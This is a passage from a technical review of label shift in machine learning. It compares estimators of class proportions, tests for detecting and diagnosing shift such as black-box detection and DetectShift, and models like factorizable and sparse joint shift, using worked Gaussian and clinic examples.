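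The method requires only that the most likely class after adjustment be correct, which is a weaker condition than requiring every probability to be calibrated. Zhang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated class ratios on CIFAR-10, multiplied by 1,000, for a severe shift and 2,500 held-out source examples. Vector scaling calibrates probabilities using a separate multiplier and constant for each class.

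| Estimator | No calibration | Temperature scaling | BCTS | Vector scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting predicted classes | 50.1 | – | – | – |
| RLLS | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| EM | 14.1 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| LEIP | 12.6 | 7.6 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

Calibration mattered far more than the choice between EM and LEIP. With no calibration or temperature scaling alone, RLLS was the most accurate. Adding per-class constants to the calibration reversed the order, though not always by much. With 4,000 held-out examples, RLLS and EM with BCTS were almost tied, at 2.8 each. The comparison also depends on what the estimated proportions are divided by to get ratios. Following earlier work, the researchers used the classifier's average prediction on held-out data. When they used the actual class frequencies instead, EM and LEIP beat RLLS even without calibration.

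LEIP can be biased when the classes overlap. In the two-Gaussian example, with exact posteriors and unlimited data, its first three steps give 18.8%, 15.8% and 8.6% positives, while EM would return 10%. LEIP assumes that the most confident predictions are almost all correct. The example violates this assumption, but digits and clear photographs nearly satisfy it.

Zhang and colleagues also adjusted the posteriors with each estimator's ratios. Accuracy rose slightly under the most severe shift and hardly changed under milder ones. Average recall, the mean of the per-class hit rates, fell sharply under the severe shift. They concluded that current methods of adapting classifiers are not consistently effective. But a correct adjustment should often lower average recall, because it weights every class equally, however common each is in the target. In the two-Gaussian example, moving to the best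 threshold raises accuracy from 84.1% to 93.0% and lowers average recall from 84.1% to about 72%. If missing a rare class is especially harmful, the developer should account for that harm when choosing the threshold.

### Entropy-regularised estimation

Another option is to discourage overconfidence during training, so that the probabilities need less correction afterwards. In *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025) add a penalty to the log loss that is largest when the network puts all its probability on one class. They then estimate the class ratios by maximum likelihood.

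Their method had a lower mean squared error than maximum likelihood with an ordinary network on MNIST and CIFAR-10, across a wide range of shifts and target sample sizes. They don't state in the main text whether they recalibrated the ordinary network, so the comparison doesn't show that the penalty is better than BCTS. With unlimited data, the penalty would make a flexible model less confident than the true posterior. It helps only as far as it offsets a network's usual overconfidence, and the right strength depends on the network and the data.

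Wu and colleagues also applied the method to distributed learning, where several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Each has its own class proportions in training and in use. Each participant estimates its ratios locally and shares only those ratios, which determine the class weights for joint training. The table gives average accuracy with five participants. Federated averaging, the standard method, averages the participants' models without class weights.

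| Dataset | Federated averaging | Estimated class weights | True class weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 54.7% | 75.2% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.2% | 56.4% | 57.9% |

On Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, the best of the four unweighted methods reached 57.7%. The weighted models trained for only 5,000 steps, while the others trained for 10,000 or 15,000, so it is unclear whether the weights would keep their effect over longer training. With 200 participants, the gain over federated averaging on CIFAR-10 was only 2.7 points in a single run.

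### Sources that violate label shift

When a developer has labelled data from many hospitals, most of the hospitals may fit the label-shift assumption while a few do not, perhaps because of a different scanner or careless labelling. In *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025) estimate the target class proportions while ignoring the sources that fit badly.

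For each source, the method mixes the source's class distributions in candidate proportions and measures the distance between the mixture and the target inputs. If label shift holds for that source, the true proportions give a close match. The developer sets an upper limit on the share of bad sources. The first of two passes drops that share of the sources, choosing the ones whose removal leaves the remaining distances most alike, and finds the proportions that best fit the rest. The second pass repeats this using the change in each source's distance relative to the first estimate.

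The second pass is more precise because a source's distances from two nearby candidate proportions share much of their noise. Subtracting one distance from the other removes this shared noise, which makes the bad sources easier to identify. Xu and colleagues prove that the bad sources' contribution to the final error is roughly proportional to √(ε/n), where ε is the fraction of sources that are bad and n is the number of examples per source.

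The method depends on most sources having the same p(x|y) as the target. If only the target hospital has the new scanner, all the sources differ from the target in the same way, and dropping a few of them does not help.

### Decision models without a known training prior

Every estimator so far uses the source proportions p(y), but a general-purpose model may have no training data for the task from which to estimate them. Iqbal and colleagues studied typed decision models, which take an input and a list of options and return a probability for each option. A bank might use one to route customer messages, sending a message to a human when the model is less than 90% confident. If an outage raises the share of messages that are complaints from 10% to 40%, that threshold may no longer work as intended.

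They replaced p(y) with an implicit prior, the model's average prediction on a set of unlabelled development examples. They tested this on Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026, using five public datasets that they resampled to change the class proportions. EM with the implicit prior reduced Jev's expected calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech. The effect on the other three datasets was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

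The implicit prior can be far from the real proportions. On financial sentiment, Jev gave "neutral" an average probability of 41%, although 59.5% of the development examples were neutral. Yet using the real proportions in EM made calibration worse than no correction on both datasets, for every untrained model that Iqbal and colleagues tested. The implicit prior works better because it is consistent with the model's posteriors, so EM leaves the predictions roughly unchanged when nothing has shifted. It does not make those posteriors correct, and they describe the method as an empirical correction without a guarantee.

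Correction worked much better with labelled examples. On hate speech, Jev's average calibration error under shift was 27.1% without correction and 25.4% with EM alone. BCTS followed by EM, which requires labelled development examples, reduced it to 7.1%. Most of that improvement came from fixing miscalibration that existed before the shift. Jev also assigned a probability of exactly zero to the right answer in 0.4% to 7% of test examples, depending on the dataset. Multiplying by a class ratio cannot correct these errors because the probability stays at zero.

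### When the inputs within a class also change

All these estimators assume that p(x|y) stays the same, and small violations can distort their estimates. Suppose a recalibrated instrument adds 0.2 to every x in the two-Gaussian target, a fifth of the standard deviation within each class. The source classifier now flags 27.9% of the target instead of 22.7%. BBSE counts the whole increase as extra positives and estimates their share at 17.7% instead of 10%. If the instrument subtracted 0.2, the estimate would be 3.5%.

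The corrected classifier can still be much better than the original. After the increase of 0.2, the uncorrected threshold of zero has an error of 20.2%. Adjusting the posteriors with the wrong estimate of 17.7% moves the threshold to 0.77 and reduces the error to 8.6%, compared with 7.0% for the best possible threshold. But the estimated proportion would still be seriously wrong, which matters if the goal is to track how common a disease is.

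In their 2023 experiments on quantification, González, Moreo and Sebastiani simulated several kinds of shift. Many estimators that worked well under label shift did not work well under other kinds, and no existing method handled them all.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues extended their guarantee for RLLS to cases where p(x|y) changes slightly. The bound on excess error grows by 2(1 + λ) times the average of |1 − p(x|y)/q(x|y)| over the target. For the instrument that adds 0.2, that average is about 0.16, so with full correction the bound grows by about 64 percentage points, although the wrong estimate actually raises the error by only 1.6 points. Wu and colleagues blurred some images and changed their brightness, and their estimator still had a lower error than ordinary maximum likelihood. These changes were mild and varied randomly between images, whereas a new scanner alters every image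 in the same direction.

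## What unlabelled target data can and cannot establish

The estimators above return class proportions whether or not label shift holds, so a developer would want to check the assumption before acting on the result. Unlabelled target inputs can sometimes show that label shift is false, but never that it is true. They cannot refute covariate shift if every target input could also occur in the source.

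### Two explanations for the same inputs

Suppose the developer in the two-Gaussian example has so many target inputs that q(x) is known exactly. It is a mixture of nine parts negative density to one part positive density. Two different joint distributions produce it:

- If label shift holds, 10% of the target is positive, and half of the inputs near x = 1.10 are positive.
- If covariate shift holds, the posterior is still σ(2x). Then 28% of the target is positive, and so are nine in ten of the inputs near x = 1.10.

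More target inputs would not help, because the two distributions differ only in the labels. The choice between them still matters for the threshold.

| Threshold | Error if label shift holds | Error if covariate shift holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.55 | 8.7% | 18.4% |
| 1.10 (full correction) | 7.0% | 22.3% |

The full correction reduces error by 8.9 percentage points under label shift and increases it by 6.4 in the other case. If these are the only two possibilities, the correction lowers the expected error when the developer thinks label shift is at least 42% likely. A developer who considers the two equally likely does best with a threshold of 0.55, which has an expected error of 13.6%. But the developer has to base the probability of label shift on something other than the target inputs.

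### Why only label shift can be refuted

Covariate shift places almost no restriction on the target input distribution q(x). Drawing labels from the source posterior p(y|x) for any target inputs gives a joint distribution that satisfies covariate shift and has q(x) as its input distribution. The only condition on the target inputs is one that density-ratio weighting also requires. Tasche (2026) gives this construction in general form.

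Label shift is much more restrictive. It requires

q(x) = Σ q(y) p(x|y),

so the target inputs must be a mixture of the source class distributions. With two classes, the developer can adjust only one number, the share of positives, to match the whole distribution of x.

In the two-Gaussian example, the average of x² gives a simple check. It is 2 in both classes, so under label shift it must also be 2 in the target, whatever the class proportions. When the recalibrated instrument adds 0.2 to every target reading, the average falls to 1.72. With 1,000 target inputs, that is about 3.6 standard errors below 2, which is strong evidence against label shift.

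If the average had been 2, the developer would have learned much less, because the covariate-shift explanation in the table above has the same inputs as the label-shift one. Neither this check nor any other check on inputs can distinguish the two.

#### Tasche's impossibility statement

In his 2023 paper, Tasche states that data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift, even when p(x, y) and q(x) are known perfectly. This is correct when q(x) is a mixture of the source classes, because both assumptions then fit. When q(x) is not such a mixture, label shift is false, as in the check on x². Covariate shift still fits, but it would fit any q(x), so the inputs give no reason to prefer it to a third kind of shift.

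Tasche's later paper also describes targets that label shift cannot produce. If each of N classes has a normal distribution on a line, no mixture of them can match a target density with N + 1 peaks. He concludes that label shift usually fits an observed target only approximately. So the 2023 statement is too strong if read literally, because unlabelled target data can sometimes rule out label shift, even though they cannot establish covariate shift.

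### Testing whether the target is a mixture

Testing a mixture directly is hard when x is an image, so it helps to work with a summary g(x), such as a classifier's score. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, base both an estimator and a test on such a summary. Their ratio estimator of the share of positives is

(average of g in the target − average of g among source negatives) / (average of g among source positives − average of g among source negatives),

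cut off at 0 and 1. If g is the predicted label, this is the two-class version of BBSE.

The estimator requires only that g(x) have the same distribution within each class in the source and the target. Vaz and colleagues call this assumption weak prior shift, and full label shift implies it. Under weak prior shift, the target distribution of g(x) is a mixture of its distributions among source positives and source negatives. Their test checks whether any such mixture fits within sampling error. If none does, the developer can reject weak prior shift, and therefore full label shift too. Vaz and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other method for testing label shift or related assumptions.

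Comparing several summaries shows how the test gets its power. Under label shift, every valid estimator converges to the same share of positives. With the recalibrated instrument, they disagree:

| Estimator | Estimated share of positives |
|---|---|
| EM, using the full source posterior | 16% |
| BBSE, using predicted labels | 17.7% |
| Ratio estimator with g(x) = x | 20% |

The disagreement between the estimates shows that the label shift assumption is false, but the true share, 10%, lies outside their range.

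A yes-or-no prediction works well for estimating class proportions but is nearly useless for testing whether label shift holds. The source classifier flags 15.9% of negatives and 84.1% of positives, so any flagged share between those figures exactly matches some mixture of the two classes. Only a share outside that range would count against label shift. With more classes, BBSE likewise has as many unknowns as equations, which usually leaves nothing to test. The developer needs a finer summary of the classifier's output for the test, such as the predicted probabilities.

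Lipton and colleagues suggest checking many summaries of the inputs at once. The developer weights the source examples by the estimated class ratios, then uses a kernel to compare their inputs with the target inputs, as in kernel mean matching. If label shift is a good approximation, the remaining difference should be about the size expected from sampling error and error in the estimated ratios.

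Tasche proposes a check that uses known subgroups, such as age groups. Under label shift, the inputs of each class keep their distribution within every age group as well as overall. A clinic can therefore estimate the disease rate separately for young and old patients, average the two rates weighted by each group's share of the target data, and compare the result with an estimate from all patients together. A difference beyond sampling error is evidence against label shift.

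#### What a rejection means for the correction

Even when a test rejects label shift, correcting the classifier for it can be better than leaving the classifier uncorrected. With the recalibrated instrument, correcting with BBSE's wrong estimate cut the error by more than half. Neither label shift nor covariate shift holds there, but the label-shift correction comes much closer to the best threshold.

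With enough data, a test will reject the label-shift assumption over differences too small to matter, and with little data it may miss a serious violation. The size of the mismatch is therefore more informative than whether the test rejects, though it doesn't show how the labels have changed.

### Black-box shift detection

Lipton and colleagues introduced a different test, black-box shift detection, in the same paper as BBSE. It checks for any change between source and target by running a classifier on held-out source data and on target data and comparing the two distributions of predictions. Under label shift with an invertible confusion matrix, these distributions are the same if and only if the class proportions are the same.

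In the two-Gaussian example, the share of inputs flagged as positive falls from 50% to 22.7%. Fifty target inputs would usually be enough to notice the drop, since about 11 would be flagged instead of 25. The method avoids comparing images directly because standard two-sample tests lose power as the number of dimensions grows.

Lipton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST by removing some of the fives from the source data. They compared a small network's predictions on 20,000 validation images and 20,000 test images using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. When nothing had shifted, the p-values were uniformly distributed, so a developer could set the false-alarm rate. When half of the fives were missing, the test detected the shift more often than a kernel test on the images themselves, and was nearly as powerful as a test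 that used the true labels. Training the network for longer increased the test's power.

#### What an alarm means

Inferring a change in class proportions from a change in predictions relies on the label-shift assumption. Without it, an alarm shows only that the inputs have changed in a way that affects the predictions. In the two-Gaussian example, the flagged share falls to 22.7% whether the target arose by label shift or covariate shift. Under covariate shift, the alarm is correct, but the source classifier is still the best possible and needs no correction.

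A test that detects no shift is also inconclusive. Suppose positives fall to 10% while a recalibrated instrument adds 0.87 to every reading. The classifier still flags about 50% of inputs, so a test on predicted labels would miss both changes. Comparing predicted probabilities would show that the inputs have changed.

Lipton and colleagues recommend combining detection with estimation when shifts are rare. If the class proportions haven't changed, a noisy correction can damage the classifier, so the developer corrects it only after a test detects a shift. This doesn't prevent the developer from applying the label-shift correction to another kind of shift.

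### The *Failing Loudly* experiments

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared black-box detection with other ways of noticing a shift. Each method first reduces the images to a simpler representation and then runs a statistical test on it. The representations included:

- the original pixels
- 32 numbers from principal components analysis, a random projection or an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and reconstruct images)
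- a label classifier's predicted class or its full set of predicted probabilities
- the output of a domain classifier.

The tests depended on the representation. For predicted classes, the researchers used a chi-squared test on the class counts. For predicted probabilities, one option was to run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each class's probability and raise an alarm if the smallest p-value fell below 0.05 divided by the number of classes. This threshold, 0.005 for ten classes, keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%. They trained the domain classifier on half of the data and tested whether its accuracy on the other half differed from 50%.

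Rabanser and colleagues ran the experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 10 to 10,000 target images, and averaged the results over five random splits of the data. The simulated shifts included removing examples of one class, adding random noise and making adversarial changes, which are small alterations designed to fool a classifier. They tested most shifts at several strengths and on 10%, 50% or all of the target images.

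Tests on the output of a pretrained label classifier performed best overall, and they worked well even for shifts that violated the label-shift assumption, such as added noise. Because they respond to many kinds of change, they are good at detecting that some shift has occurred but poor at identifying it as label shift.

In the two-Gaussian example, both kinds of classifier divide the inputs at x = 0. The domain classifier has to learn that boundary from half of the available source and target inputs, while the label classifier already has it, which suggests one reason why a label classifier can do better. In the experiments, domain classifiers had the advantage of helping to characterise a shift, because a developer can look at the images they most confidently assign to the target. To judge whether the shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest obtaining true labels for those images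 and checking the original model's accuracy on them.

### Factorizable joint shift

If the inputs cannot decide between label shift and covariate shift, one response is to use a model that allows both. He and colleagues proposed factorizable joint shift in 2021, which assumes that

q(x, y)/p(x, y) = a(x) b(y)

for some functions a and b. Covariate shift is the case where b is constant, and label shift is the case where a is constant. In general, b(y) need not equal the class ratio v(y), because a(x) also changes the class proportions.

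Tasche proves that this model amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, an observation he credits to Dong and colleagues. The covariate shift does not change the posterior, so with two classes the target odds at every x are the source odds multiplied by b(1)/b(0). A developer who knows that ratio can compute the target posterior from the source posterior.

The target inputs do not determine the multiplier, because every row of this table describes a factorizable joint shift that exactly matches the target inputs of the two-Gaussian example.

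| Multiplier b(1)/b(0) | Share of positives | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | −0.55 |
| 1 (covariate shift) | 28% | 0 |
| 1/3 | 17% | 0.55 |
| 1/9 (label shift) | 10% | 1.10 |
| 1/81 | 3% | 2.20 |

In the row for 1/3, a label shift first reduces the positives from 50% to 25%. A covariate shift then changes the inputs to match the target, which reduces the positives to 17%. More generally, Tasche reports that with two classes, some factorizable joint shift fits any target inputs and any share of positives strictly between 0% and 100%. Estimating class proportions with this model therefore requires a further constraint.

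The model becomes useful if the developer knows the target's class proportions from another source. With two classes, exactly one multiplier fits those proportions. For example, if a clinic learned from a public health survey that 17% of its patients were ill, it could adjust its classifier using the multiplier 1/3, without assuming pure label shift or pure covariate shift.

#### The 2026 extension

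Tasche's 2026 paper extends the theory to labels of any kind, including numerical ones such as the length of a hospital stay. For numerical labels, the target average of y at a given x is a weighted average of the source labels at that x, with weights b(y). He also extends the EM algorithm to such labels. He proves that the input distribution implied by the estimated label distribution never moves further from the target input distribution, measured by KL divergence, from one round to the next.

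Many solutions exist, so the algorithm selects one by setting b(y) equal to the class ratio v(y). If it converges under suitable conditions, the result is a factorizable joint shift that fits the target inputs exactly, even when pure label shift doesn't. The posterior formula is the same as under label shift, so Tasche argues that an imperfect label-shift fit need not matter to a developer who only wants the posterior.

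This reassurance depends on the constraint being true. The target with the recalibrated instrument is itself a factorizable joint shift. Moving both Gaussians by 0.2 changes the log odds by a constant, which together with the change in class proportions multiplies the odds by about 1/13. EM instead estimates 16% positives and multiplies the odds by about 1/5. Its solution also matches the target inputs exactly, so the developer would see no sign that the correct share of positives is 10%.

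Tasche connects the constraint to generalised label shift, which is label shift in a network's learned features. If those features keep all the information about the label in both domains, the original inputs follow a factorizable joint shift with b(y) = v(y). A developer could then skip learning the features and run EM on the original inputs. But this requires every target input to be possible in the source, so it would not replace learned features when the shift is from photographs to cartoons. The paper's results are theoretical and leave the computational properties of these methods to future work.

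### Sparse joint shift

*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) uses a different restriction, called sparse joint shift. The label and a few input features can change together in any way, but the distribution of the remaining features, given the label and the shifted features, must stay the same. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts which customers will leave a company, and the rate of leaving rises in some states and falls in others. Within each state, the other features of customers who leave are distributed as before, and so are those of customers who stay.

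When no features shift, the model is label shift. It also includes sparse covariate shift, in which only a few features drive the change. It can describe either the clinic's move to an older district or the rise in disease by treating age as the feature that may shift.

Suppose the clinic also records whether patients cough. At any age, 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones do.

| Situation | Old patients who cough | Young patients who cough | Patients who are old |
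|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 24% | 11.4% | 50% |
| After the move | 24% | 11.4% | 80% |
| After the rise in disease | 30% | 12.2% | 52% |

Within each age group, the clinic can solve for the disease rate as BBSE does. After the move, it finds the original 20% for old patients and 2% for young ones. After the rise, it finds 28% and 3%. Weighted by the age mix in each case, both sets of rates give the correct overall disease rate of 16.4%. Tasche describes this procedure for any feature or combination of features that divides the data into groups.

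The clinic can also tell the two situations apart without labels, because only the rise in disease changes how often patients of the same age cough. This relies on the assumption that age is the only feature that shifts by itself. If coughing could also change by itself, ordinary covariate shift on both features would explain the last row of the table equally well, and the estimated disease rate would be 13.4% instead of 16.4%.

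#### When the solution is unique

The clinic knew which feature might shift, but Chen and colleagues prove that the target inputs can determine the joint distribution even when the developer knows only that at most m features shifted. This holds, roughly, if the remaining features can still distinguish the classes after setting aside the shifted features and any other set of up to m features. Formally, the source densities of the different classes must be linearly independent over those remaining features.

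This explains why the shift must be sparse. If more than half of the features may shift, the two sets can cover all of them and leave nothing to identify the classes. The clinic has only two features, age and coughing, so even m = 1 is too many if it doesn't know which one might have shifted. The two-Gaussian example has a single feature, so allowing it to shift allows every possible change in the joint distribution.

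The theorem also guarantees uniqueness only among sparse joint shifts. It does not rule out an ordinary covariate shift that changes many features and could produce the same input distribution.

#### The experiments

Chen and colleagues' method, SEES, weights the source examples so that their inputs match the target inputs, using weights that depend on the label and only a few features. SEES-d, for discrete features, tries each possible set of shifted features, while SEES-c, for continuous features, uses a penalty to keep the set small. SEES then uses the weighted examples to estimate how much a model's accuracy has changed in the target.

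In one test, the model predicted whether a person would test positive for COVID-19. In the source data, the positive rate was 40% among both older and younger people. In the target data, the researchers raised it to 80% for the older group and 50% for the younger group. The correct weight for a positive case is therefore 2 for an older person and 1.25 for a younger one, so no single weight is correct for all positives. SEES-d correctly identified age as the shifted feature. The table compares SEES-d with BBSE and with KLIEP, which assumes covariate shift.

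| Method | Mean squared error of weights | Estimated accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SEES-d | 0.002 | 16.7 |
| BBSE | 0.144 | 26.3 |
| KLIEP | 0.573 | 1.6 |

The true gap was 15.5 points. A developer using KLIEP would have concluded that the shift barely affected the model, while one using BBSE would have considerably overestimated the gap. The simulated shift satisfied the assumptions of SEES and violated those of the other two methods, so this test shows what happens when the developer chooses the right model of the shift.

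Tests on natural shifts are more informative. Chen and colleagues split three datasets by US state or by year and trained a gradient-boosting model on one part to predict labels in another. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | Employment | Income | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEES-c | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| SEES-d | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
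| BBSE | 5.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| KLIEP | 5.2 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

SEES-c had the lowest error on all three datasets. The paper's headline reduction of up to 66% is relative to KLIEP on the insurance data. On the same data, SEES-c's advantage over BBSE was only 19%, and SEES-d was slightly worse than BBSE, although the paper describes SEES as consistently better.

In further simulations, the estimation error often grew as more features shifted, because there were more weights to estimate. Under pure label shift, both versions of SEES did slightly worse than BBSE because they allowed for changes that did not occur. The developer also has to decide which features may shift, or at least how many. Tasche considers the choice of features an open problem when theory doesn't determine it, and he warns that Chen and colleagues' two brute-force methods of finding them may be unreliable.

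## Identifying the type of shift with target labels and causal knowledge

Label shift and covariate shift can produce the same target inputs, so a developer needs other information to tell which one occurred. Knowledge of how the data arise takes little effort to use but can mislead. With labels for some target examples, which take more effort to get, the developer can test directly whether p(y|x) and p(x|y) have changed.

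### Causal and anticausal prediction

A classifier can predict an effect from its cause or a cause from its effect. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, call these causal and anticausal prediction. Using a gene's DNA sequence to predict how a cell will splice it is causal, while recognising a handwritten digit is anticausal because the digit the writer intended causes the image.

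Their argument assumes that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect is independent of how often each cause occurs. If the distribution of the cause changes, there is then no reason to expect the mechanism to change as well. This gives a simple rule:

- If inputs cause labels, the mechanism is p(y|x). A change in p(x) should leave it alone, which is covariate shift.
- If labels cause inputs, the mechanism is p(x|y). A change in p(y) should leave it alone, which is label shift.

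The rule doesn't cover changes in the mechanism. Schölkopf and colleagues do not prove it, and their evidence is indirect. If the assumption holds, extra unlabelled inputs from the same distribution should be useless for causal prediction but may help anticausal prediction. They checked this against results from three earlier studies of semi-supervised learning, which trains on labelled and unlabelled data together. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) describes the results as agreeing with the prediction. This agreement supports the asymmetry between cause and effect but provides little evidence about which shifts occur in practice.

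The same asymmetry appears in the methods for estimating class proportions. Under label shift, BBSE and EM can extract information about the target posterior from unlabelled inputs, which contain no such information under covariate shift.

*Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) observes that classifiers more often seem to solve anticausal problems. Label shift is therefore the more natural starting assumption for many of them.

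### Where the causal rule fails

#### Selection

Suppose a disease affects 10% of a town, and 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people have a cough. The disease causes the cough, so the rule suggests label shift. But the training data come from a clinic whose patients include everyone with a cough and only a fifth of those without one. In the clinic's records, 25% of people are sick, and 95% of the sick and 36% of the healthy have a cough.

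When the developer applies the classifier to the whole town, the share of sick people falls from 25% to 10%, and p(x|y) changes too. The posterior stays the same, since about 47% of people with a cough are sick in both populations, as are 2.4% of people without one. This is covariate shift, because attendance depended only on the input. BBSE would fail here and estimate a negative share of sick people, because only 17% of the town has a cough, a smaller share than among the clinic's healthy patients.

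Selection can also produce label shift in a causal problem. Researchers studying whether smoking causes cancer might recruit equal numbers of people with and without cancer. The input, smoking, is the cause, but recruitment depends only on the label, cancer, so p(x|y) is the same in the study as in the general population. If selection depends on both the input and the label, both conditional distributions can change.

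#### Inputs that include causes and effects

Many datasets include both causes and effects of the target. A clinic might record age, which affects the risk of disease, and coughing, which the disease causes. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) studies such inputs and notes that covariate shift then holds only if the change of domain does not act directly on the effects. Moving to a district with older residents meets this condition if only the age distribution changes. If the new district also has polluted air that makes healthy people cough, the probability of disease given age and coughing changes, so covariate shift no longer holds.

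An outbreak can violate the assumptions of both covariate shift and label shift. Suppose half the patients are old, and a virus raises the risk from 2% to 10% among the young and from 20% to 28% among the old. The posterior has changed, so this isn't covariate shift. It isn't label shift either, because the share of sick patients who are old falls from 91% to 74%. But if the disease still causes coughing at the same rate, label shift holds within each age group, as in sparse joint shift.

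#### Changed measurement

A new scanner alters the image after the disease has had its effect, so p(x|y) changes even if the disease is just as common as before. The posterior usually changes too. If an instrument adds 0.2 to every x in the two-Gaussian example and half of the cases are still positive, the posterior moves from σ(2x) to σ(2x − 0.4). At x = 0, the probability of a positive label falls from 50% to 40%.

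Researchers in medical imaging often call this covariate shift anyway, as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues do in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024). They warn that correcting for label shift can drastically worsen calibration when a scanner caused the change, and that methods that make images from different scanners look alike will not correct for a change in prevalence.

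Their method tries to separate the two without target labels. It estimates the target's class proportions, resamples the source to match them and compares image features again. If the difference is no longer significant, the method attributes the shift to prevalence. If the difference remains, the shift is covariate or mixed. This is a form of mixture test, so it would classify a covariate shift as a prevalence shift whenever both produce the same inputs. (The paper's formal definition of prevalence shift says that p(y|x) stays fixed, but the resampling step needs p(x|y) to stay fixed.)

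Roschewitz and colleagues also found that tests on a classifier's outputs detect some changes much better than others. With 250 mammography exams, a test on the outputs detected 25% of scanner changes, while tests on features from trained image networks detected at least 80%. The output test was better at detecting changes in prevalence. A developer who monitors only predictions could therefore miss a new scanner.

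### DetectShift

With some target labels, the developer can test both conditional distributions. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, propose a method called DetectShift, which tests five null hypotheses: that the source and target have the same p(x, y), p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x). It measures each departure by a KL divergence of the target from the source. For the inputs, this is

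KL(X) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))].

KL(Y|X) is the divergence between the source and target posteriors at each input, averaged over the target inputs. KL(X|Y) is the divergence between the source and target input distributions within each class, averaged over the target classes. Each is zero only if the two distributions it compares are the same.

The method has five steps:

1. Pool the labelled source and target examples, mark each with its origin, and split the pool into a training part and a test part.
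2. On the training part, fit three domain classifiers, which predict the origin from x and y together, from x alone and from y alone. Their odds, rescaled as for the density ratio, estimate the ratios of target to source probability.
3. Average the logarithm of each ratio over the target examples in the test part. This gives KL(X,Y), KL(X) and KL(Y). With a discrete label, class counts can give KL(Y) directly.
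4. Subtract to obtain the two conditional divergences.
5. Calculate a p-value for each hypothesis.

Step 4 works because the joint ratio factors in two ways. Its logarithm is log(q(x)/p(x)) plus log(q(y|x)/p(y|x)), and also log(q(y)/p(y)) plus log(q(x|y)/p(x|y)). Averaging over the target gives

KL(X,Y) = KL(Y|X) + KL(X) = KL(X|Y) + KL(Y).

#### The two-Gaussian example

The table gives the exact divergences, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), for three targets. The first two have identical inputs. The third combines label shift with the instrument that adds 0.2 to every reading.

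| Divergence | Label shift | Covariate shift | Label shift and new instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(X,Y) | 0.368 | 0.195 | 0.388 |
| KL(X) | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.134 |
| KL(Y) | 0.368 | 0.100 | 0.368 |
| KL(Y\|X) | 0.173 | 0 | 0.254 |
| KL(X\|Y) | 0 | 0.095 | 0.020 |

The conditional divergences distinguish the first two cases, but KL(X) does not. In the third case, neither covariate shift nor label shift holds exactly, and a test with a large enough sample would reject both. Comparing the sizes of the conditional divergences is more useful. KL(X|Y) is less than a tenth of KL(Y|X), so label shift is a much closer approximation than covariate shift.

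#### How the tests work

For the joint distribution, the inputs and the labels, DetectShift uses permutation tests. If the source and target have the same distribution, the marks showing each example's origin are arbitrary. The developer shuffles them B times and recalculates the divergence each time. The p-value is

(1 + number of shuffles with a divergence at least as large as the original) / (B + 1).

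To test whether p(x|y) differs between domains, the developer shuffles the domain labels only within each class. This preserves each domain's class proportions but breaks any link between domain and input among examples of the same class.

Testing for a shift in p(y|x) is harder, because a continuous input almost never occurs twice, so there are no sets of labels to shuffle at a given x. DetectShift uses a conditional randomisation test instead. The developer fits a model of y given x to the labelled training data from both domains, replaces the target test labels with random draws from that model, and recalculates the divergence. Repeating this shows how large the divergence tends to be when p(y|x) is the same in both domains.

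A poor domain classifier makes all of these tests less powerful, but it does not raise the false-alarm rate of the permutation tests for a discrete label. The test of p(y|x) also depends on the model that generates the replacement labels. The bound on its false-alarm rate includes the distance between the modelled and true distributions of the whole set of test labels, so small errors at each input can add up. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) gives a general hardness result for this family of tests. Without repeated inputs, a test must make an assumption about how the posterior varies between neighbouring inputs.

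### What DetectShift found

In simulations with two classes and three normally distributed inputs, Maia Polo and colleagues changed the class proportions and the class means separately. With 2,500 training and 2,500 test examples, the tests detected a shift about 5% of the time when nothing had changed and almost always when the change was large. Changing one distribution did not set off the test for the other. With 500 examples in each set, DetectShift was about as powerful as standard tests for changes in p(x) and p(y), and more powerful for changes in both conditional distributions. For p(y|x), however, the researchers supplied the exact conditional distribution, which a developer would not know.

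They also constructed label shifts from real images and text by splitting Tiny ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a set of Amazon reviews so that some classes were more common in the source and others in the target. DetectShift found changes in every distribution except p(x|y), which is the correct pattern for label shift. The alternative tests missed the change in p(y|x).

#### Digits and credit records

Another experiment used MNIST digits as the source and mixed in up to 50% of digits from USPS, a second handwritten collection. DetectShift found changes in p(x) and p(x|y), but not in p(y) or p(y|x). The collections differ in how their images look, but an image of a digit nearly determines its label, so the posterior barely changed. The causal rule would have suggested label shift instead, since the digit causes the image. The model trained only on MNIST was a logistic regression too simple to fit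 the true posterior, and density-ratio weights improved it.

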